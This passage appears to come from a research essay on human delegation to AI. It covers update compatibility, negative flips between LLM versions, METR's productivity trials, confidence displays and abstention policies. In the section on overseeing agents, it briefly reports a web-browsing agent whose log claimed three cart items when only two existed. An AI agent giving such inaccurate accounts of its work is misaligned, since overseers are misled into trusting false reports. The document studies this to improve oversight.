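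Qi and Wang have no data of their own on workers' beliefs, but they cite a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster, but took 19% longer when they used them. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had saved them time. Today's tools are far more capable, so the slowdown may well be out of date. But the experiment still shows why researchers need to measure saved effort instead of relying on what people report, since a worker who seems to have traded some accuracy for time may have saved no time.

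### What the firm would want to correct

Qi and Wang also consider a firm that pays each time a worker uses the AI. Because workers don't pay this expense, they start more projects and review each one less than the firm would like, even if their beliefs about the AI are correct. Overestimating the AI widens the gap between what workers do and what the firm wants. When overestimation reduces output, the firm's profit falls faster than output does.

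A firm can benefit when its workers underestimate α. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the firm, the firm pays 0.1 for the AI on each project, and αs is 0.347. The firm's profit per hour is about 0.321 if workers have correct beliefs, 0.193 if they think α is twice its true value, and 0.323 if they think it is half. Workers who think α is half its true value review more than is best for their own output, but this happens to bring them closer to what the firm wants.

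Qi and Wang examine one remedy, charging workers part of the AI's cost. Workers then pay something for each extra project, which encourages them to start fewer and review them more carefully. In the paper's numerical examples, charging workers the full cost can raise the firm's profit when the AI is cheap. When it is expensive, workers charged the full cost may stop using it, so the firm does better by paying a share. Workers who overestimate the AI keep using it at higher charges. If the charge makes them stop, their output can jump, because they had been doing worse with the AI than without it.

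The other remedy is to correct workers' beliefs about the AI, for example by training them or telling them how often it fails on their kind of task. In the model, this never hurts the worker, whether they overestimated or underestimated the AI. The firm reliably gains from correcting an overestimate but may lose from correcting a mild underestimate, so a firm that cares only about profit might warn its staff about the AI's failures and say little about its strengths.

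## Updates that break what users have learned

Correcting a user's beliefs about an AI system helps only while those beliefs stay true, and an update can make them false. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting it on them because she doesn't know it has changed.

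The doctor knew from long experience where the system worked, and she was right until the update. Now she is mistaken about which cases it gets wrong. She didn't overestimate the system overall, and she may even underrate the new version if she still thinks it is right 95% of the time.

The update raises average accuracy, but it isn't an objective improvement because the new version is worse on some patients. The earlier guarantee for users who delegate by a fixed rule therefore doesn't apply. The update hurts the doctor because she keeps using the same rule.

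### Five new mistakes

Suppose an old model gets 80 of 100 cases right and a new one gets 85. The new model fixes 10 of the old model's mistakes but gets 5 cases wrong that the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility score of an update as

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Here the score is 75/80, or about 0.94. An update from 80 to 85 correct could score anywhere from 0.81, if all 15 of the new model's mistakes were new, to 1, if none were. If the score is 1 and the update fixes some old mistakes, the update is an objective improvement on these cases.

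Suppose a user knows exactly where the old model fails. They accept its answer in 80 cases without checking and do the other 20 themselves, always correctly. Under the payoffs Bansal and colleagues used in their experiment, the user earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for doing a case themselves once effort is subtracted.

With the old model, the user earns 320 cents. After the update, they accept the same 80 answers, but 5 are now wrong, so they earn 300 − 80 = 220 cents. They also gain nothing from the 10 mistakes the update fixed, because they still do those cases themselves. If they learned the new pattern, they would earn 340 cents.

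A user who never learned where the old model failed, and accepts every answer, goes from 0 to 100, while the update hurts a user who had learned exactly where the old model failed.

The 5 new mistakes do damage only because they fall in cases the user doesn't check, and they would be harmless in cases the user handles themselves. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it adds no mistakes where a particular user trusts the system, and globally compatible if it adds none at all.

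A user who checks a random tenth of the answers they accept would find one of the new mistakes only about once in every 200 cases. Someone who never checks would discover the mistakes only through their consequences, which may take months to appear.

### The experiment with Marvin

Bansal and colleagues hired people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer each time. Players could accept it or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

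Players saw the result of every decision, but the right answers were random, so nobody could learn to spot defects. Players could only learn when to trust Marvin, which might, for example, be wrong about every blue square. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted every recommendation earned nothing on average.

At round 75 of 150, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the pattern of failures stayed the same. A second group had a compatible update, which might narrow the failures from all blue squares to small blue squares. A third had an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right. A comparison group had no update.

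Compatible updates improved players' results. Players with the incompatible update did worse than those with no update, even though their version of the AI, Marvin, was more accurate. Their performance fell after the switch but stabilised before the game ended, so the disruption was temporary and lasted fewer than 75 rounds.

A temporary disruption can still outweigh the benefits of an update. In the example with 100 cases, the user loses 1 cent per case until they learn the new pattern and gains only 0.2 cents per case afterwards. Over 75 rounds, they would gain overall only if they learned it within about 12 rounds.

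The game made learning unusually easy because failures followed a simple rule and feedback was immediate. In real work, people would probably take longer to learn when an updated system fails. But they may also know less about when the old version failed, so an update would make less of their knowledge obsolete.

### Training a model to keep its right answers

Developers usually train a new model without considering which cases the old one got right. To measure the effect on compatibility, Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, then trained replacements on 5,000. The replacements were better at all three tasks, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. These scores may be lower than those for more routine updates, because the training data grew 25-fold.

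Their remedy changes what the new model learns to minimise:

new loss = L + λ · D

L is the ordinary penalty for mistakes. D is the same penalty applied only to cases that the old model got right. If λ is 0, training is unchanged. If λ is 1, a mistake on a case that the old model got right counts twice as much as any other mistake.

Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was less reliable. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other approaches, such as setting a limit on new mistakes during training or keeping the old model running and choosing between the two models' answers.

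Raising λ makes the new model more compatible but eventually less accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, while later gains reduced it more. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the full version of the paper, recommends that developers explore this trade-off before choosing a model.

The right balance between accuracy and compatibility can differ between users. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises an AI system's accuracy on skin moles from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on the face. The doctor may keep trusting the system where it has become worse, or may notice the drop and stop trusting it altogether. The paper's method gives extra weight to the kinds of cases a particular user has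 seen, so the system loses less accuracy in staying compatible with what that user has learned.

Martinez and colleagues report that personalization improved the trade-off by around 20% on average, but results varied widely between users. The improvement was about 300% for one user. In a test with ten students, the median improvement was about 10%, and three students had slightly worse results than with the ordinary method. Students whose data differed most from everyone else's tended to gain most. The "users" were students whose answers the model was predicting, and none of them relied on its predictions, so the test doesn't show whether the method helps people delegate better.

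### Accuracy where it matters to the user

Compatibility isn't the only reason to prefer a less accurate model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that accuracy is wasted on cases that the user will do anyway. In their model, the user sees an AI system's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or does the task. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one loses β, and doing the task takes effort worth λ (a different λ from the one in training). A user who would be right with probability a accepts the answer when the system's confidence is at least

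a − λ/(1 + β)

For a user who is always right, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. The table compares two invented models for this user over 100 cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases above the threshold, all right | 40 | 60 |
| Cases below the threshold | 60 | 40 |
| Right answers below the threshold | 42 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 80% |
| User's payoff | 40 + 60 × 0.5 = 70 | 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80 |

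Model A is more accurate overall, but many of its right answers are in cases where the user ignores it. Model B is less accurate in those cases, which doesn't matter because the user ignores it there too, and it gives the user 20 more answers they can safely accept than Model A does.

The argument for such models is sound, but building them is harder. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the user's expected payoff, which rises when a model is more confident in the right answer. Expected payoff rose on most datasets. But the payoff users would actually have received, which depends only on whether the answers they accept are right, fell on all four real-world datasets. The users were simulated and always followed the threshold.

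### Do new language models make new mistakes?

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive language models, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. All were fairly small and available for anyone to download. In every pair, the newer model scored 4 to 20 percentage points higher on average. Yet on one programming test, each newer model failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved.

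Sheng and Lu call these new mistakes negative flips. The negative flip rate is 1 minus the compatibility score, so none of the five updates scored above 0.92 on that test. In one example from a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

New mistakes are hard to anticipate. On multiple-choice questions, they occurred mostly where the old model had been unsure, but on the programming test, the old model's confidence predicted them little better than chance. Users therefore can't assume that an update will make worse only the answers that already looked doubtful.

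Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This fixes some of the mistakes the new model introduced but loses some of its improvements. Of the three cases they highlight, only one had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

Commercial models show the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query. They counted a grade as right if it matched a human assessor's. The table combines their results from two sets of queries, and compatibility is calculated from their figures.

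| Update | Right before | Right after | Right before, wrong after | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23% | 39% | 6.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 3.5 | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | 0.89 |
| Gemini Flash 3.7 to 3.8 | 49% | 49% | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's right answers, but it must be a share of all answers, because otherwise accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the questions that GPT-4o Mini had answered correctly. The Gemini Flash Lite update is closer to the doctor's case, since accuracy rose while about one in nine of the old right answers became wrong.

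With a second, more structured set of instructions, GPT-5 Mini matched human assessors more often than GPT-4o Mini did, and only 11.5% of answers went from right to wrong. The earlier results therefore don't show that GPT-5 Mini is generally worse at judging relevance. Users also learn how to instruct a model, and that knowledge can go out of date too.

### When users lose a model they know

The best-known protest against a model update began in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes. These users had learned its quirks and built their prompts and routines around it, and felt that the update had made that effort worthless.

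About twice as many posts (27%) expressed emotional attachment. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found a similar pattern in 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working together. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability.

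Losing a valued companion can make a user worse off by their own standards, but it isn't a mistake about delegation. The posts don't show whether anyone wrongly trusted GPT-5 with a task that GPT-4o had done well. They also come from people who chose to join a protest, and Lai's sample includes only 381 accounts.

Users welcome some new models and dislike others. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after model releases. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points around the release of GPT-5, and sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1. The negative share fell by 10.5 points around the release of Anthropic's Claude 4, and users were especially enthusiastic about its coding tool.

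Announcing a model's replacement at least warns users that what they know may be out of date. Wu describes a less visible change from September 2025, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Users who know one model's weaknesses can't make good use of that knowledge if they don't know which model is answering.

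### What developers offer

Developers who build on OpenAI's models get more time to adapt than people who use ChatGPT. They can often choose a dated version, called a snapshot, that stays fixed until OpenAI shuts it down. OpenAI says it emails affected customers before retiring a model. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down several image models and recommended a replacement for each, according to its *Deprecations* page. In an earlier email to developers, which a user posted on OpenAI's forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a group of older models over three to six months.

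Fixed versions aren't always available. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed snapshot of the later GPT-4o that developers could use as "chatgpt-4o-latest". Developers had about three months' notice before OpenAI ended access to it in February 2026, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reported. ChatGPT users had about two weeks' notice before GPT-4o's final removal that month.

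A migration period gives people time to test a new model on their own tasks while the old one is still available. This helps a company with a set of test cases more than someone who uses a chatbot for many different things. Users also don't learn from a shutdown notice where the replacement will make new mistakes.

### The case against holding back

Delaying or weakening updates to protect experienced users leaves other people worse off. Suppose a developer can release either the new model from the earlier example, which gets 85 cases right but makes 5 new mistakes, or a compatible one that gets 83 right and makes no new mistakes. The table gives users' earnings in cents per 100 cases.

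| User | Old model | More accurate update | Compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps accepting the same 80 cases | 320 | 220 | 320 |
| Learns the new pattern at once | 320 | 340 | 332 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 60 |

The compatible update protects the first user but leaves the other two worse off than the more accurate model would. New users have no old habits, so they also do better with the more accurate model, whether they learn when it fails or accept everything it produces. If a product is growing quickly, new users may soon outnumber the people whose knowledge the developer is trying to preserve.

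Most experienced users will eventually learn the new pattern. Until then, they earn 1 cent less per case with the more accurate update than with the compatible one, and afterwards they earn 0.08 cents more. They gain overall only if they learn it within about the first 7% of the cases they use that version for. Frequent releases make this harder. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash within three and a half months in 2026, so a user who always had the latest version may have had only weeks with each.

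Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping the old version available alongside the new one during transitions, which avoids forcing the same choice on everyone. But the developer has to keep running both, and users who stay with the old version until it closes will still have to relearn then.

Reversing an update can do more damage than the update did. In Yu and colleagues' test, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of answers from right to wrong, while moving back would do the same to 21.8%. A developer who withdraws an update after complaints could therefore hurt users who have already adapted to it.

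## Whether experience or design corrects the mistake

A user who over-delegates may notice the poor results and stop. Players of the Marvin game recovered from an incompatible update within 75 rounds, but the game showed them the result of every decision, and most users get much less feedback.

### What users don't see

People see results only for the option they choose. Experience should therefore correct overestimates of an AI agent more readily than underestimates, because someone who overestimates the agent uses it and sees some of its failures, while someone who underestimates it may never use it. But the person who uses the agent no longer sees what they would have achieved alone. For example, a donor who lets an AI system decide the size of a gift knows how much it gave, but not how much they would have given after reading the charity's accounts themselves.

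Users can take a long time to correct a mistaken belief about an AI's reliability, even when its failures are obvious. Suppose the software engineer's coding agent succeeds 60% of the time, but she believes it succeeds 75% of the time, and it is worth using only above 70%. In ten tasks, the agent has about a 38% chance of succeeding at least seven times, which would make it look worth using. She would need roughly 100 results to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence. At two features a week, that takes almost a year, and the agent's developer may have replaced it several times by then.

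Some failures are never discovered. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person who supervises a machine that makes repeated high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. A doctor who sends a patient home without a biopsy learns nothing, so their trust in the machine doesn't change (ESMT Berlin, *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, 2023).

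An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are ill. Machine A recommends biopsies for 12 of them and for 5 healthy patients, while machine B recommends biopsies for 8 of them and for 1 healthy patient. Each machine makes 13 mistakes. A doctor who follows every recommendation sees that A was right in 12 of 17 biopsies (71%) and B in 8 of 9 (89%). B looks much better, although it misses 12 ill patients and A misses 8.

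The model in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* produces two kinds of lasting failure. The supervisor may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. Or the supervisor may come to believe that the machine is better than they are when it isn't, so that experience leads to over-delegation instead of correcting it.

### Developers who thought they were faster

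Experience also did not correct people's beliefs in METR's 2025 trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

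AI increased the time the developers took by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Their error shrank by only 4 percentage points, from 43 to 39, after an average of about 15 tasks each. The measured times came from the developers' own reports, so they had the information they needed to notice the mistake.

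No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. They have overestimated their own time by about half, which makes working without AI look like a much worse alternative than it is.

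The developers could also choose not to use AI whenever they expected it not to help. If they had judged this correctly and cared only about time, being allowed to use AI would not have slowed them down on average. Some may have accepted longer hours for easier work, but that doesn't explain why they thought they had saved time.

METR's later estimates no longer show a slowdown. Even when it reported the slowdown, METR (2025) considered the finding that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down. In August 2025, it began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones, although both confidence intervals include zero.

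METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them unaided. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. As tools improve, fewer people are willing to work without them, so both users and researchers have a harder time learning how well people would do on their own.

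METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. METR could inspect the public work of two respondents who had claimed at least tenfold gains in value, and was confident that both had overstated them. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR suspects this is because they know about the earlier trial. If so, learning about the bias can reduce it, but the staff may also be overcorrecting or doing different work.

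METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two models, which avoids having to find people willing to work without AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone worked on the same task, so the pilot can't show whether a better model leads people to delegate the wrong tasks. Testing that would require the same random assignment, but with participants free to choose what to delegate.

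### Confidence displays

If experience doesn't correct users' beliefs, better design might still help them delegate well. Agarwal and colleagues compared several designs in a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. For some statements, they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of how likely the statement was to be true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true really were true.

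In the second stage, 2,000 people each worked under all five policies in the table. The time is the average a person spent per statement, counting statements the AI decided alone as zero.

| Who decides | What people see | Right answers | Seconds of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | no AI estimate | 68.9% | 48 |
| People | exact AI estimate | 72.3% | 45 |
| People | one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 |
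| AI when confident, people otherwise | no AI estimate | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | exact AI estimate | 74.9% | 20 |

A confidence display tells users how reliable the system is on the task in front of them, which is the kind of local knowledge Gans's traveller needed. In this experiment, it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. But GPT-4o alone would have got 73.3% right, so people who saw its estimates still did slightly worse than if they had followed them. Because participants relied on the AI too little, the experiment is good evidence that confidence displays help such users, but not that the displays restrain people who over-rely on AI.

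The display also works only if the system's confidence is informative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and over 420 people on knowledge, reading long documents and spotting deception. The AI alone got 68.9% of questions right. It was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so using its confidence to decide when to take a person's answer instead raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect division of the work could have reached about 78%.

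Confidence about facts doesn't help much with tastes either, since a system can be certain how effective a charity is and still give more than the donor would want. A more direct way to correct either kind of projection would be to show users what the system would choose, such as a gift of 49 tokens out of 100, before they delegate.

### Coarser signals and selective advice

A vague confidence signal can lead to better decisions than an exact one. Suppose an AI system is 70% sure of half its answers and 90% sure of the rest, and is right that often. A user who believes they are right 75% of the time follows only the answers marked 90% and uses their own judgment for the rest. If the user is right only 60% of the time, they get 75% right overall. If the system instead marks every answer "likely right", meaning 80% on average, the user follows them all and gets 80% right.

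The same label hurts someone who really is right 75% of the time. With exact figures, this user follows the AI only when it is 90% sure and gets 82.5% right, but with the label they get 80%. Coarse signals therefore help users who overrate themselves, but they do so by hiding information that better-calibrated users could use.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which showing people a two-level signal, equivalent to a simple recommendation, worked better than showing them the full probability. Letting the AI decide alone would have worked better still, because it already had all the information that people had. In the fact-checking experiment, the three-level signal did about as well as exact estimates.

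A system can also stay silent unless its advice is likely to help. Gali Noti and Yiling Chen tested this approach in 2023, and it improved people's decisions more than giving advice on a fixed basis. In the fact-checking experiment, people left to decide the uncertain cases did almost as well without the AI's estimate and spent less time overall.

### Systems that abstain or ask

In the table's last two policies, the AI abstains when it is unsure and hands the case to a person. Compared with showing people every estimate and letting them decide, these policies raised accuracy by more than two points and cut the time people spent by more than half.

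Agarwal and colleagues chose these policies with a method that other designers could reuse. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of such cases that people get right when they see x. An AI that decides alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". People should therefore decide whenever

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

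When the AI's estimate was 50%, for instance, people were right 62% of the time, so the decision should go to them. The same was true for estimates between 33% and 69%. The researchers measured V in a first experiment with 1,501 participants and used it to predict how all five policies would perform. Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the later result. Economists call V a sufficient statistic because a designer who knows it doesn't need to know why people respond as they do.

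The method can also predict what happens when the AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access gets 86.4% of the statements right on its own. The best policy gives people only 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and their help adds less than half a percentage point to accuracy. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. But these predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates exactly as they responded to GPT-4o's in 2024. An upgrade that changes how much people trust the AI could change V, and the designer would then have to measure it again.

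A system can ask for help with part of a question instead of handing over the whole thing. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break hard questions into smaller ones and ask people about those where its confidence was below 80%. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but did not rise on spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

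### Accepting wrong answers with confidence

Designs that help people use good suggestions don't necessarily help them reject bad ones. Xu and colleagues also tried showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points when the AI's suggestion was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

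People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell the difference somewhat, but not nearly well enough. If the AI is right 38% of the time, people adopt about 29 right suggestions and 38 wrong ones for every 100 questions. People will therefore accept many wrong suggestions from an assistant that advises mainly when it is unsure.

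Reviewing an agent's work is harder still. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping cart that contained only two.

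The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. A sample this small can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and the time saved is a benefit. But if an interface makes people more confident without helping them catch more mistakes, it could lead them to delegate tasks they should do themselves.

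### Release, correct or delay

A developer with an improved system can release it, release it and correct users' expectations, or delay its release. For the earlier example of an upgrade that raises the value of delegating from 40 to 50, the table shows how each choice changes the welfare of users who overestimate or underestimate this value by 15. It also includes a blanket warning, which lowers everyone's estimate by 15.

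| User | Outside option | Release only | Release and correct beliefs | Release with blanket warning | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates, keeps the task now | 60 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overestimates, already delegates | 45 | +10 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Overestimates, already delegates | 52 | +10 | +12 | +12 | 0 |
| Underestimates, keeps the task now | 30 | +20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Underestimates, keeps the task now | 45 | 0 | +5 | 0 | 0 |

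Releasing the upgrade and correcting beliefs is at least as good as any other choice for all five users. It protects the user with an outside option of 60, leads the user at 52 to take back a task they should not have delegated, and shows the underestimating user at 45 that the system is now worth using. This fits Qi and Wang's finding that correcting workers' beliefs never hurts those workers. The blanket warning protects the overestimating users equally well, but it stops the underestimating user at 30 from gaining 20. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is closer to a blanket warning, while a success rate for the user's own kind of task is closer to a correction.

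It is hard to get people to act on the correction. Dell'Acqua's recruiters sometimes overruled even an AI that they had been told was almost always right. But a partial correction can still prevent much of the loss. The user whose outside option is worth 60 keeps the task if their estimate falls from 65 to just below 60, which removes only a third of the error. When outside options are spread evenly from 0 to 100, halving everyone's overestimate eliminates three quarters of the welfare loss it causes. This is because the first people to keep their tasks are those with the best outside options, who lose the most by delegating.

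Delaying the upgrade protects the user at 60 but denies everyone else its benefits. The upgrade's gains far outweigh its losses when outside options are spread evenly, so a developer who can't correct beliefs would usually do more good by releasing it than by waiting. The case for delay is stronger when few people already delegate and many are about to start, or when the next version will be good enough to skip the harmful range. Delay also gives the developer time to test on a small group whether the correction changes what people delegate.
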